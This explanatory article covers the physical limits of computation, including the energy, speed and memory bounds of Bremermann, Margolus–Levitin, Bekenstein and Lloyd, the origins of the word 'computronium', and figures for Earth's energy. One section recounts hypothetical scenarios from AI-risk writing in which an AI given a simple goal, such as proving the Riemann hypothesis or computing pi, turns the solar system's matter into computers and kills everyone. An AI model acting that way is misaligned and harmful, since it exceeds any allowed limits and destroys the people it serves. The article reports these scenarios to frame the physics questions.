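# Physical limits of computation and planetary matter as computing substrate

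## Computers as physical objects

The laws of physics limit how many steps any computer can take per second, how much information it can store, and how little heat it can give off while it works. Physicists and computer scientists began to work out these limits in the 1960s, mostly with small devices in mind, but the same formulas hold for any amount of matter. This raises the questions of how much computation a machine could get from a planet if it could rearrange the planet's matter at will, and what reason it would have to do so.

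Computation has physical limits because matter carries it out. Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, start from the observation that a computation is a physical process whether a chip, an abacus or a brain performs it. They then ask how much energy the process takes, how long it lasts and how large the apparatus has to be. Landauer (1991), a physicist at IBM, adds that the parts must be ones that our universe supplies. An argument that assumes endless memory or perfectly exact components does not describe a machine that anyone could build.

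According to the physicist Seth Lloyd in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the energy in a device limits its speed, and the number of its degrees of freedom limits the information it can process. (A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a thing can vary, such as the position of an atom along one axis.) Signals also cannot travel faster than light, and waste heat must be removed. These two constraints matter little for a pocket calculator but a great deal for a computer the size of a planet. Sandberg (1999) points out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that they conflict, because a compact machine has short signal delays but is hard to cool, while a spread-out one is easy to cool but has longer delays.

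### Bits, operations, energy and entropy

A bit is the smallest unit of memory, something with two distinguishable states, like a switch. Two switches have four joint settings, ten have 1,024, and n have 2^n. Margolus counts the states of particles the same way in *Crystalline Computation* (1998). If n particles sit on a lattice and each has a spin that can point one of two ways, together they have 2^n distinct quantum states, as many as n ordinary bits.

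An operation is one elementary logical step, such as flipping a bit. Computer makers usually quote speed in a larger unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic step on floating-point numbers (a binary version of scientific notation). Numbers in the common 32-bit format have 24 significant binary digits, so multiplying two of them by the textbook method takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, which must then be added up. One FLOP therefore takes hundreds of operations or more, and treating a physicist's count of operations as a count of FLOPs overstates the machine's performance by at least that factor.

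Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A phone battery holds roughly 50,000 joules, so a phone that draws two watts empties it in about seven hours. Energy and power set different limits on a computer. The energy present in a machine limits its speed, even if the machine never turns that energy into heat. The energy that flows through the machine has to leave again, so cooling limits how much power it can use.

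Entropy measures how many ways an object's microscopic parts could be arranged without an outside observer noticing a difference. Ten coins under a cloth could lie in any of 1,024 patterns, so they have ten bits of entropy. If somebody turns them all heads up, only one pattern remains and the entropy is zero. Physicists write S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The logarithm makes the entropies of two separate objects add up, since their numbers of arrangements multiply. To push entropy S into surroundings at temperature T, measured in kelvin above absolute zero, a machine must release at least T × S of heat. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin.

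The numbers in this subject run from 10^-21 to beyond 10^50, so people compare them by order of magnitude, meaning by factors of ten. A factor of two rarely matters, but two people whose estimates differ by twenty orders of magnitude are usually answering different questions.

### Where "computronium" comes from

The word "computronium", for matter turned entirely into a computer, came from the same small group of researchers who worked on the physical limits of computation. Edward Fredkin, who led the Information Mechanics Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sponsored a 1981 conference on physics and computing with Landauer (MIT Endicott House, *Tomorrow's Computer, Yesterday*). Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli belonged to Fredkin's group and studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell's next state depends only on the cells near it. In *Invertible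 Cellular Automata*, Toffoli and Margolus (1990) described one goal of computer science as modeling whatever computing apparatus people can ultimately build out of the physical world.

Margolus describes one example, a rule that conserves energy and is reversible. Each cell of a square grid, coloured like a chessboard, holds a 0 or a 1. In the first half-step, the black cells stay fixed and each white cell flips only if exactly two of its four neighbours hold a 1. In the second, the white cells stay fixed and the black cells follow the same rule. If each pair of neighbours has one energy when they agree and another when they differ, the total energy never changes, because a cell that flips agrees with two neighbours before the flip and with the other two after it. Repeating a half-step undoes it, so the past can always be recovered from the present state.

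In real microscopic physics, too, influence is local, energy stays constant, and the past can be recovered from the present. Margolus argues that hardware with these features could in principle do more logic in less space and time, and with less heat, than any other kind of computer.

In 1991 Toffoli and Margolus gave the name "programmable matter" to a dense array of such tiny processors, and that August Ivan Amato reported on their ideas in *Science* under the headline "Speculating in Precious Computronium". Toffoli and Margolus also built CAM-8, a mesh of processors that ran in lockstep on ordinary memory chips. Toffoli (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates the machine to 1987–1993 and presents it as an embodiment of programmable matter. According to Margolus, it worked as its designers expected but had less impact than they had hoped. It was a thousand times more cost-effective than conventional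 supercomputers for the simulations it suited, but researchers already had access to supercomputers and knew their software.

Margolus still expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be large crystalline arrays of identical, reversible elements. If the elements were of molecular size, he wrote, a small chunk of this "computeronium" (his spelling) would outperform all the world's computers of the time combined. He did not expect it to be a quantum computer, because he thought large superpositions were too delicate for everyday work. The spelling "computronium" was already in circulation. When a correspondent asked Leitl whether he had coined the word, Leitl (1998) replied by pasting in this passage from Margolus with the shorter spelling.

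The meaning has since widened. *Computronium*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as any arrangement of physical resources optimized for use as a computing substrate, with no mention of crystals or cells. *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"* (Gildert, 2011) gives a stricter definition, in which every atom does useful computing and the machine wastes as little energy as possible. Gildert doubts that anyone can obtain such a machine. In her view, atoms are already computing, and one can regard the universe as a very efficient computation of itself, so the difficulty is in making matter compute what people care about.

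This objection has force, because a stone passes through an enormous number of states every second and nobody can use it to add two numbers. *When does a physical system compute?* explains the difference between a stone and a computer in terms of engineering. A scientist whose theory fails to match a physical system changes the theory, whereas an engineer starts from the computation that somebody wants and changes the system until it matches closely enough. These changes take atoms and energy. Margolus has a partial answer, which is that matter needs less changing when the program resembles its own dynamics, but most programs that people want to run do not resemble a lattice of spins. The number of states that matter can pass through is therefore an upper limit on useful computing, but it does not show how far below that limit a working machine would fall.

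### How the question reached arguments about AI

Early explanations of why anyone would want so much computing focused on civilizations. Sandberg argued in 1999 that the parts of a growing civilization compete for resources, expand until they fill the available niche, and create new demand by expanding. He concluded that information processing grows exponentially until it meets a physical or technical limit or the pattern of growth changes. His "superobjects" were computers of planetary size or larger, including Matrioshka brains, which are nested shells around a star.

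Writers on superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far above the human level, have described scenarios that involve only one agent with one task. In LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into computronium to do so, killing everyone. The idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. For a fuller discussion, LessWrong refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, an early book-length treatment by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

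*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), an early academic paper on threats to human survival, named both nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of unprecedented opportunity and risk. The planetary scenario needs both, since a machine must have a goal that calls for the matter and the technology to rearrange it. According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, his 2014 book *Superintelligence* used calculating pi as an example of a harmless-looking goal that a powerful machine might pursue without limit.

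The machine in these stories seeks more hardware only because it helps with another goal, such as finding a proof or calculating more digits of a number. People dispute whether almost any goal would lead a machine to do this. That dispute is about agents and their reasons, so physics cannot settle it, but we can use physics to work out how much computing there is to gain.

### Bounds, estimates and measurements

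Answers to that question use three kinds of number, which writers often mix. A bound follows from physical law and holds for every possible machine. An estimate depends on technology that may never exist. A measurement is a value observed on real hardware. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published a text that distinguishes bounds from estimates. According to the text, nobody yet knows which proposed device will prove most useful, but all of them must obey the physical constraints on handling information. *The Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2002) applies this even to reversible and quantum computers, which may get around some obstacles but remain subject to basic limits.

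Switching speeds show why it matters whether a figure is a measurement or an estimate. The figures that Sandberg collected in 1999 include a measured switching time of 7.8 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for a laboratory transistor. The engineer Eric Drexler's design for a computer made of sliding molecular rods, which nobody had built, had an estimated switching time of around a nanosecond, over a hundred times slower. A futuristic design need not beat existing hardware in every respect, and its advantage may be size or heat instead.

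*Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* calculates that an advanced civilization could run 1.4 × 10^25 virtual brains in real time on a computer with the mass of one human brain, 1.4 kilograms. It starts from a theoretical ceiling of roughly 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram of matter and supposes that such a civilization could use one-billionth of it. It sets the human brain at 10^16 operations per second, the top of a range that starts at 10^14. The arithmetic is correct, but the one-billionth is not based on any machine design, and a different guess could change the result by many orders of magnitude. The result is therefore an estimate rather than a physical limit, even though the calculation starts from one. The paper acknowledges that our civilization is extremely far from such technology.

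The formula E = h/t, where h is Planck's constant and t is the time a step takes, is sometimes mistaken for a fundamental limit on the energy a fast switch uses up. Landauer complained, in a remark that Sandberg quotes, that people publish such napkin calculations. The formula resembles a true statement about the energy a switch must contain, but this does not mean that the switch must turn that energy into heat. A good deal of confusion about the limits of computing comes from treating the energy contained and the energy lost as the same.

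### Earth in figures

For a planet, the relevant inputs are its matter and power supply. Figures for human energy use are rounded and change from year to year.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass of Earth | 5.97 × 10^24 kg |
| Mean radius | 6,371 km |
| Sunlight absorbed | about 1.2 × 10^17 W |
| World primary energy use | about 600 × 10^18 J a year, or 1.9 × 10^13 W |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh, or about 55 GW on average |

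The figure for sunlight is calculated from Earth's radius, R. At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. Earth blocks a disc of area πR², or 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, so it intercepts 1.74 × 10^17 watts. It reflects about 30 per cent of this to space and absorbs the rest. Primary energy is energy as it enters the economy, in coal, oil, gas, uranium, wind and other sources, before power stations and engines lose part of it as heat. The data-centre figure is the annual total divided by the 8,760 hours in a year.

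The Earth absorbs about six thousand times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses, and roughly two million times as much as all data centres draw. Averaged over the planet's entire mass, however, the absorbed power is only 2 × 10^-8 watts per kilogram. A human brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram, some 700 million times more.

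## How energy limits the number of operations per second

A computer has to change to compute, and in quantum mechanics a system's energy limits how fast it can change. A system with a definite energy E has a phase, an angle that makes E/h full turns per second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. No measurement can reveal a single phase, so a system with one exact energy never appears to change. A system that visibly changes is in a superposition, a combination of several energies whose phases turn at different rates, and the change comes from the shifting differences between those phases. Phases turn faster at higher energies, so a system with little energy above its minimum can change only slowly.

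An operation must also change a system's state enough for a measurement to detect the difference. Physicists call two states orthogonal if a single measurement can tell them apart with certainty, such as a bit that is definitely 0 and the same bit when it is definitely 1. The speed limits below restrict how quickly a system can pass from one state to an orthogonal one.

### Bremermann's limit

The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed an energy-based limit on computing speed in 1962. A machine carries information in physical marks, such as holes in a paper tape, and another part of the machine must measure a mark to use it. Bremermann supposed that the marks are amounts of energy and that the machine can put at most E_max into them. If its measurements are accurate to ΔE, it can hold the most information by dividing the energy into E_max/ΔE marks, each present or absent, which gives E_max/ΔE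 bits. He used Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in the form ΔE × Δt ≥ h, which means that a measurement lasting Δt cannot resolve energy differences smaller than h/Δt. The machine can therefore read at most E_max/h bits per second. A machine of mass m contains at most mc² of energy, so the limit is mc²/h bits per second.

Bremermann rounded this up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. He wanted to show that computers would never solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities through speed alone. Chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves, and a one-kilogram computer at his limit would need roughly 10^70 seconds to process one bit for each. He also applied the limit to a computer as massive as the Earth.

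Bremermann (1967), in *Quantum noise and information*, derived the same limit by considering the signals inside the machine. A signal of frequency ν comes in quanta of energy hν, and one quantum cannot have more energy than the whole system, so ν cannot exceed mc²/h. Equivalently, a machine needs a mass of at least h/c², or 7.4 × 10^-51 kilograms, for every bit per second it transmits.

Bremermann called his 1962 limit a conjecture, and his argument assumed that reading a mark always means measuring energy. A later theorem established a limit close to his, but the proof needed a different argument.

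### The Margolus–Levitin bound

Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated system needs at least

t = h/4E

to reach an orthogonal state. Here E is the system's average energy, measured from the lowest energy it can have.

The proof is short. Write the starting state as a superposition of energies E_n, with the lowest set to zero, and let p_n be the probability that a measurement would give E_n. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

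S(t) = Σ p_n [cos(E_n t/ħ) − i sin(E_n t/ħ)], where ħ = h/2π.

The overlap S starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the two states are orthogonal. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting E_n t/ħ for x, multiplying by p_n and summing over all the energies turns the cosines into the real part of S, the sines into minus its imaginary part, and the x terms into Et/ħ. When S is zero, both parts are zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t ≥ h/4E.

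A system with only two energies, 0 and 2E, reaches the bound exactly if it starts in an equal superposition of the two, which has average energy E. The phase of the lower-energy component stays fixed while that of the other completes 2E/h cycles per second. After half a cycle, which takes h/4E, the two phases are opposite and the state is orthogonal to the initial one. Another half-cycle returns the system to its initial state. If E is one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules, typical of an electron in a chemical reaction), each half-cycle takes about 10^-15 seconds.

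Physicists already had a similar bound, h/4ΔE, in which ΔE is the spread of the energy instead of its average. That bound alone did not rule out very fast operations at low average energy, because a system with a small chance of having a very high energy can have a low average and an enormous spread. Margolus and Levitin's bound rules them out because it depends on the average energy.

According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), a "faithful" state, in which every condition of the system has a nonzero probability, never reaches this speed limit. Physicists use faithful states to describe objects that are warm throughout.

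### Both limits for one kilogram

One kilogram has a rest energy mc² of 8.99 × 10^16 joules, which gives these rates:

| Limit | Formula | Rate for 1 kg, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | mc²/h | 1.36 × 10^50 bits |
| Margolus–Levitin, long sequence of new states | 2mc²/h | 2.71 × 10^50 changes |
| Margolus–Levitin, swing between two states | 4mc²/h | 5.43 × 10^50 changes |

The factor of four between the first row and the last is the product of two factors of two. The first arises because Bremermann treated mc² as the maximum energy, whereas the Margolus–Levitin formulas treat it as the average. A system that runs through a long sequence of new states at full speed is spread evenly over all energies from zero to the maximum, so its average energy is half its maximum, and E_max/h and 2E/h describe the same rate. The second arises because a system can alternate between two states twice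 as fast as it can move through a long sequence of new ones. In a closed cycle of N states, each step takes at least (N − 1)/N × h/2E, which is h/4E for two states, h/3E for three, and close to h/2E for long cycles.

A program that never repeats itself resembles the long sequence of distinct states, and Margolus and Levitin used the rate for that sequence when they said that an extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second. Lloyd used the faster rate, 4E/h, for his imagined computer of one kilogram and one litre. The two rates differ by a factor of two, which hardly matters at the scale of these numbers.

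### Dividing the energy among processors

Since the limit is proportional to energy, using more processors does not raise it. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, points out that if N logic gates share an energy E equally, each runs N times more slowly than a single gate with all the energy, so the total rate is the same. One joule in a single gate allows 6 × 10^33 flips per second. Dividing that joule among a thousand gates allows each gate 6 × 10^30 flips per second, which gives the same total. Margolus and Levitin prove the same for separate systems that do not interact. The total rate for a planetary computer therefore depends on how much energy it contains, not on how that energy is divided, although a task whose steps must follow one another will run more slowly on a divided machine.

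Moving the computer does not raise the limit either. An observer on the ground would measure extra energy in a computer on a fast rocket, but Margolus and Levitin subtract a term for its momentum, which gives the same count a passenger would find.

### Why real machines are so much slower

All of these figures treat mc² as energy that a computer can use. In ordinary matter, nearly all of it is the rest energy of the protons and neutrons in atomic nuclei, and it stays there while the electrons do the computing. Even the fusion of hydrogen into helium, which powers the Sun, releases only 0.7 per cent of it. Margolus and Levitin say in a footnote that if a system cannot reach energies below some minimum, one should count its energy from that minimum. A chip's nuclei survive every operation, so one should not count their rest energy.

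Counting only the energy in chemical bonds gives a more realistic figure. Breaking a mole of carbon–carbon bonds takes about 350 kilojoules, or 5.8 × 10^-19 joules per bond. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10^25 atoms and twice as many bonds, since each atom has four bonds and each bond is shared by two atoms. The total bond energy is about 5.8 × 10^7 joules, so 4E/h gives 3.5 × 10^41 operations per second, about 1.5 billion times lower than the limit from the kilogram's full mass-energy. Even this limit is generous, because a machine that used all its bond energy would no longer be solid.

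Existing chips are far below both figures. *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (Katz and Kotler, 2026) cites a graphics processor with a volume of 744 cubic millimetres that performs 3,352 trillion operations per second. That much silicon weighs about 1.7 grams, so the rate is 2 × 10^18 operations per second per kilogram. Even if each operation consists of a thousand elementary steps, the chip falls short of the chemical figure by twenty orders of magnitude and of the mass-energy figure by twenty-nine.

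Electronic computers run far below the bound partly because each logic gate moves millions of electrons, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025). If a million electrons carry one electronvolt each, the bound would let them switch in 10^-21 seconds, but a processor's clock cycle lasts about 10^-10 seconds. Most of the chip's atoms also only hold it together. Quantum computers reach the bound if one counts only the energy of the interactions that drive their gates. The first steps of photosynthesis, in which a molecule absorbs light and passes the energy on, can also reach it.

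### Jordan's objection

The theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. This limits computing speed only if each step of a computation requires a change to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that computational steps do not require such a change.

His design has two parts, both made of qubits (quantum systems that can be in either of two distinguishable states or in a superposition of them). One part holds the data. The other is a clock, a row of qubits containing a single 1. The qubits interact so that when the 1 moves forward a place, the next gate acts on the data, and when it moves back, that gate is undone. If nothing disturbs it, the 1 behaves like a free particle on a line.

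In quantum mechanics such a particle can be a wave spread over many places at once. For a program of G gates, Jordan makes the wave about G places wide and adds idle steps before and after the program. The wave starts among the first idle steps, before any gate has acted, and ends among the last, after all of them have. Because the wave is so wide, its state at each moment overlaps heavily with its state shortly before, and it passes through only about three orthogonal states in total, however long the program is. The gates act in a fixed order, though not at definite times. In one worked example, the wave spreads a little as it travels, and the probability of obtaining the finished answer is at least 88 per cent.

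Wide, slow waves have little energy. As G grows, the energy falls as 1/G² while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G, so operations per second per joule grow without limit. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine the speed of a computation.

The theorem still holds, and 4E/h still limits any machine that has to flip a bit completely at every step, as ordinary digital computers do, but it does not limit every possible computer. With forces of fixed strength, Jordan's computer becomes slower as the program gets longer. To keep making it faster at constant energy, a builder would have to keep strengthening the forces between qubits, and Jordan leaves open whether a cap on their strength would restore a speed limit. It is also unknown whether such a delicate wave could survive noise and imperfect parts.

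Jordan suggests another limit, based not on energy but on how long signals take to pass between neighbouring qubits and how tightly qubits can be packed. In diamond, neighbouring atoms are 0.154 nanometres apart, and light crosses that gap in 5 × 10^-19 seconds. With one qubit per atom and every atom in use, a kilogram could perform roughly 10^44 operations per second. That is a few hundred times the figure from bond energies, but millions of times below the figure from mass-energy. Jordan's objection means the energy limit is not guaranteed, but it gives little reason to expect more than 10^44 operations per second from a kilogram of ordinary solid matter.

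Quantum computers also complicate the counting of operations. Katz and Kotler assume that a machine with n logical (error-corrected) qubits does the work of at least 2^n classical operations. They compare this with a classical universe that performs at most one operation per Planck volume per Planck time, the scale at which quantum mechanics and general relativity conflict. Under that limit, a laboratory of 1,000 cubic metres could perform about 2^525 operations in a year, so by their count a machine with 525 logical qubits would reach the ceiling. This would not break the Margolus–Levitin bound, which limits the steps the quantum machine actually takes. Katz and Kotler also concede that a classical process might get the same answer in far fewer than 2^n steps.

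### Gaining time through relativity

Another way to get more computing out of a machine is to let it run for longer than its user has to wait. According to relativity, if the user accelerates while the computer coasts between their parting and their reunion, less time passes for the user. Someone who accelerated at one g for ten years of their own time would find that the computer had run for about 170 years.

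Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, calculate how far this can go. Quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, an effect called Unruh radiation, and a user who accelerates too hard burns up. If the user can survive a temperature T and waits for a time τ, the speed-up α obeys

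ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ.

At 300 kelvin, the right-hand side is about 10^14 for every second of waiting, so the limit is extremely loose. To feel that temperature, a user would need to accelerate at about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared. Fuel and the strength of materials would restrict the user to far lower accelerations.

The result matters more for schemes that seem to offer infinite computing time. General relativity allows spacetimes in which a computer runs forever but its user sees the outcome after a finite time. The user could then learn whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary computer can determine for all programs. One such spacetime is anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant. The computer has to accelerate there, which exposes it to faint thermal radiation for an infinite time. A particle energetic enough to destroy it will almost certainly arrive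 eventually.

In another scheme, the user falls into a rotating black hole while the computer stays outside and sends its results in. But black holes evaporate, and the heat needed to offset the evaporation would eventually destroy the computer. The user could still gain a great deal from a single fall, so the long-run limit holds only if nobody can cross the hole's inner horizon and repeat the process. To rule this out, Borsten and Kim rely on an unproven principle of quantum gravity. They also assume that the user has a body, which excludes a user who travels as pure information at the speed of light and experiences no time on the way.

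## How much information matter can hold, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

An object can store at most as much information as its maximum entropy, measured in bits. Physicists can calculate an upper limit on this number from the object's size and energy alone, or they can count the states of a particular kind of matter. For one kilogram in one litre, the general limit is about 75 billion times the figure for hot radiation, which Lloyd used as the memory of his imagined computer.

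### The Bekenstein bound

Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, restates a limit that he proposed in 1981. If an object fits inside a sphere of radius R and has total energy E, including the energy of its mass, it can hold at most

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. This comes to 2.6 × 10^43 bits for each kilogram of mass and each metre of radius.

The argument for the Bekenstein bound starts with black holes. If a box of gas falls into one, nobody outside can observe the gas's entropy any longer, so the world's total entropy seems to have decreased, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Bousso, 2018) recounts how Bekenstein, then a graduate student, proposed in 1972 that a black hole has its own entropy, proportional to the area of its horizon (the surface from which nothing returns).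 Stephen Hawking's discovery in 1974 that black holes radiate fixed the constant of proportionality. On this view, the second law applies to the combined entropy of black holes and everything outside them, so when a box falls into a black hole, the hole must gain at least as much entropy as the box had.

A hole gains entropy by gaining energy. Anyone who wanted to break the law would therefore try to drop in a box full of entropy while adding as little energy as possible. Suppose that somebody lowers the box slowly on a rope. Its weight does work at the top of the rope, as a sinking weight drives a clock, and the energy that leaves by the rope never reaches the hole. At the horizon itself, the box would have no energy left to add. But a box of radius R touches the horizon while its centre is still a distance R away, and from there it adds an energy of ER/2r to a hole of radius r. The hole's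 temperature T satisfies kT = ħc/4πr. Its entropy, in units of k, grows by the added energy divided by kT:

(ER/2r) × (4πr/ħc) = 2πER/ħc.

If the second law holds, the box cannot have had more entropy than the black hole gained. Dividing this limit by ln 2 converts it to bits. The hole's radius and Newton's gravitational constant both cancel, so the limit depends only on the box.

### Unruh and Wald's floating box

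William Unruh and Robert Wald objected in 1982 that the box would float before it got that far. A box that hangs still near a black hole is accelerating, since otherwise it would fall, so it is surrounded by Unruh radiation. This radiation is hotter lower down and pushes harder on the bottom of the box than on the top. Pelath and Wald, in *Comment on entropy bounds and the generalized second law*, show that the box floats where it weighs as much as the radiation it displaces, as a ship does in water by Archimedes' principle. Pushing the box lower would take energy, so the best place to release it is the floating point. A box released there adds more energy to the hole than Bekenstein had counted.

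Pelath and Wald then prove that the extra energy preserves the second law. They imagine a box filled with whatever matter has the most entropy for its energy and volume. If this box drops from its floating point, the hole gains exactly as much entropy as the box carries in. If it drops from any other height, the hole gains more. A real box of the same size and energy adds the same amount of entropy to the hole and can't hold more than the imaginary one, so the total never falls. The proof does not use Bekenstein's formula. *Ten Proofs of the Generalized Second Law* (2009) adds that if objects with more entropy than the formula allows existed, a black hole would also emit them in its radiation, which would plausibly preserve the law too.

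Bekenstein replied that buoyancy matters only within about a box's length of the horizon, so a corrected derivation gives the same limit with a somewhat larger numerical factor. In *Non-Archimedean character of quantum buoyancy and the generalized second law of thermodynamics*, he calculated that buoyancy barely affects the box's descent until the last stages. Pelath and Wald found that the assumptions in an earlier version of this defence, such as a small number of kinds of particle, already imply that the box satisfies the bound by a wide margin. If they are right, the thought experiment that led Bekenstein to the formula cannot prove it.

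### Counterexamples and Casini's proof

The bound could be true even if black holes do not prove it. Page (2018), in *The Bekenstein Bound*, collects cases that seem to break it. In one, he divides a sphere into n thin shells with perfectly conducting walls and puts a single photon into one shell without recording which. Adding shells increases the number of possible states while the photon's energy stays about the same, so with enough shells the entropy exceeds the limit. Bekenstein answers that the walls are part of the system. A wall that stops light needs a minimum number of charged particles, and their mass raises the limit, 2πER/ħc, above 2n^4, while the photon's entropy is ln(3n). For ten shells, the limit is over 20,000 and the entropy is 3.4.

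Bousso sees a drawback in this defence, because hardly any system comes near the bound once every supporting part counts. "Inside a sphere" is also hard to define, since the wave that describes even a hydrogen atom fades with distance but never quite ends. Page tried counting an object as inside if no measurement outside the sphere can distinguish it from empty space. He found states that break the bound under this definition, but only when 2πER/ħc is below about 0.0001. That quantity is about 39 for a single photon with a wavelength of R and 10^42 for a kilogram in a litre, so these violations don't affect a computer.

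Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, found definitions that allow a proof. Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, so an empty region still has some entropy. Casini subtracts this background, leaving only the entropy that the object adds. He replaces E times R with a sum over the region. In the simplest case, where the region has one flat boundary, this sum weights energy by its distance from the boundary. The limit minus the added entropy then equals the relative entropy, which measures how well somebody confined to the region could tell the object from empty space. Relative entropy is never negative, so the added entropy never exceeds the limit. For a small object at a distance R from a flat boundary, the limit is Bekenstein's 2πER/ħc.

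Casini's version also answers an old worry that undiscovered kinds of particle could break the limit. If nature had a million kinds of photon, one photon of unknown kind would have 20 bits of entropy without any extra energy, and with enough kinds its entropy would exceed any limit. But empty space would also fluctuate in a million ways, which would make the photon harder to pick out. As the number of kinds grows, the entropy the photon adds levels off at the limit.

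This success makes the bound less surprising. Casini concludes that it adds no new restriction to known physics, and *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) traces it to quantum mechanics and special relativity alone, although the original argument involved black holes. The bound is therefore a firmer basis for limits on computing, since it no longer depends on a disputed argument about ropes and black hole horizons.

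Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, ask whether a limit on entropy is also a limit on memory. They call this common reading folklore and test it on messages from a sender with access to all of space to a receiver who can measure only part of it. The bound holds for ordinary bits and qubits. "Zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether a state matches a given one, can exceed it without limit as the number of kinds of particle grows. The bound holds for zero-bits too when the sender must also work within a limited region and energy budget. A computer writes and reads its memory within its own volume, so the bound seems safe to apply to computer memory.

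### One kilogram in one litre

A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. For one kilogram inside it, Bekenstein's formula gives 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

A different limit, the holographic bound, depends only on the area of the sphere. According to Bekenstein, it applies to every isolated system but is much weaker than his own bound for any object with weak gravity. It allows about 7 × 10^67 bits in the litre. To hold that many, the litre would have to be a black hole 6.2 centimetres in radius, weighing as much as seven Earths.

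### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd gave the name "ultimate laptop" to a computer with this mass and volume that runs as fast and remembers as much as physics allows. Its speed is the full mass-energy limit for a kilogram, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. (A preprint from August 1999 has half this rate, but the published article of 2000 uses the full one.)

For the memory, Lloyd converts the whole kilogram into light. He treats the contents as photons in thermal equilibrium, because a given amount of energy has the most entropy when it spreads over as many light particles as possible. Radiation of temperature T in a volume V has the energy

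E = π²V(kT)^4/(15ħ³c³).

With E = 8.99 × 10^16 joules and V = 0.001 cubic metres, the temperature T is 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of radiation is 4E/(3T), or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits. If the machine uses all these bits, it can change each one about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second.

To follow a program, Lloyd's laptop must be in one exactly known state at every moment, so its entropy is zero. The thermal calculation only counts the states it could be in. An observer who did not know the program would see a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a small piece of the Big Bang.

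The memory figure leaves out neutrinos, gravitons, and the electrons and positrons that begin to appear at such temperatures. Including them would raise the figure only slightly. Entropy grows as the fourth root of the number of kinds of particle, so ten thousand times as many kinds would give ten times the memory.

### Why the laptop stays so far below Bekenstein's bound

At Bekenstein's limit, the litre would hold one bit for every 5.6 × 10^-26 joules of energy. A photon with that little energy has a wavelength at least as long as the container, and only a few distinct patterns of such long waves fit in a litre. Putting more photons into the same pattern adds little information, because photons are identical and only their number can encode anything. A pattern that holds anywhere from zero to a thousand photons stores about ten bits.

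To hold a kilogram's worth of energy, the radiation must therefore fill patterns with shorter and shorter waves, whose photons carry more energy. At 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin, the typical wavelength is about 2.5 × 10^-11 metres, a fraction of the width of an atom. Each bit then requires 4.2 × 10^-15 joules, 75 billion times the minimum.

According to Page, the entropy of hot radiation grows as (ER)^(3/4) while the bound grows as ER, so the gap widens as a machine becomes heavier or larger. For Lloyd's laptop, Page's formula puts the radiation at 1.3 × 10^-11 of the bound, in agreement with Lloyd's 2.13 × 10^31 bits. By the fourth-root rule, there would have to be some 10^43 times as many kinds of low-mass particle to close the gap. The figure of 10^42 bits is still a valid upper limit, but Lloyd's 10^31 is more informative because nothing known that could fill the litre comes near that limit.

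### Errors and heat

Every real computer makes errors. An error-correcting code can detect them, but the computer must then release the record of the errors into its surroundings as heat. Lloyd supposes that the laptop does this by radiating at the temperature of its memory. A ten-centimetre cube at 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin could radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second from its surface. Since the laptop performs 5 × 10^50 operations per second, it overheats unless fewer than one operation in ten billion goes wrong.

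Even with so few errors, 4 × 10^26 watts would flow through the machine, slightly more than the Sun's total output. The laptop would have to take in energy equivalent to its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a computer should run more slowly than the energy limit permits.

Cooler surfaces radiate far less heat. At 300 kelvin, the same cube radiates 28 watts, enough to carry away about 10^22 erased bits per second. If it cooled itself only by radiation at that temperature, it would hit this limit long before it reached the energy limit on speed, unless it made almost no errors and erased almost nothing.

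### Compression to a black hole

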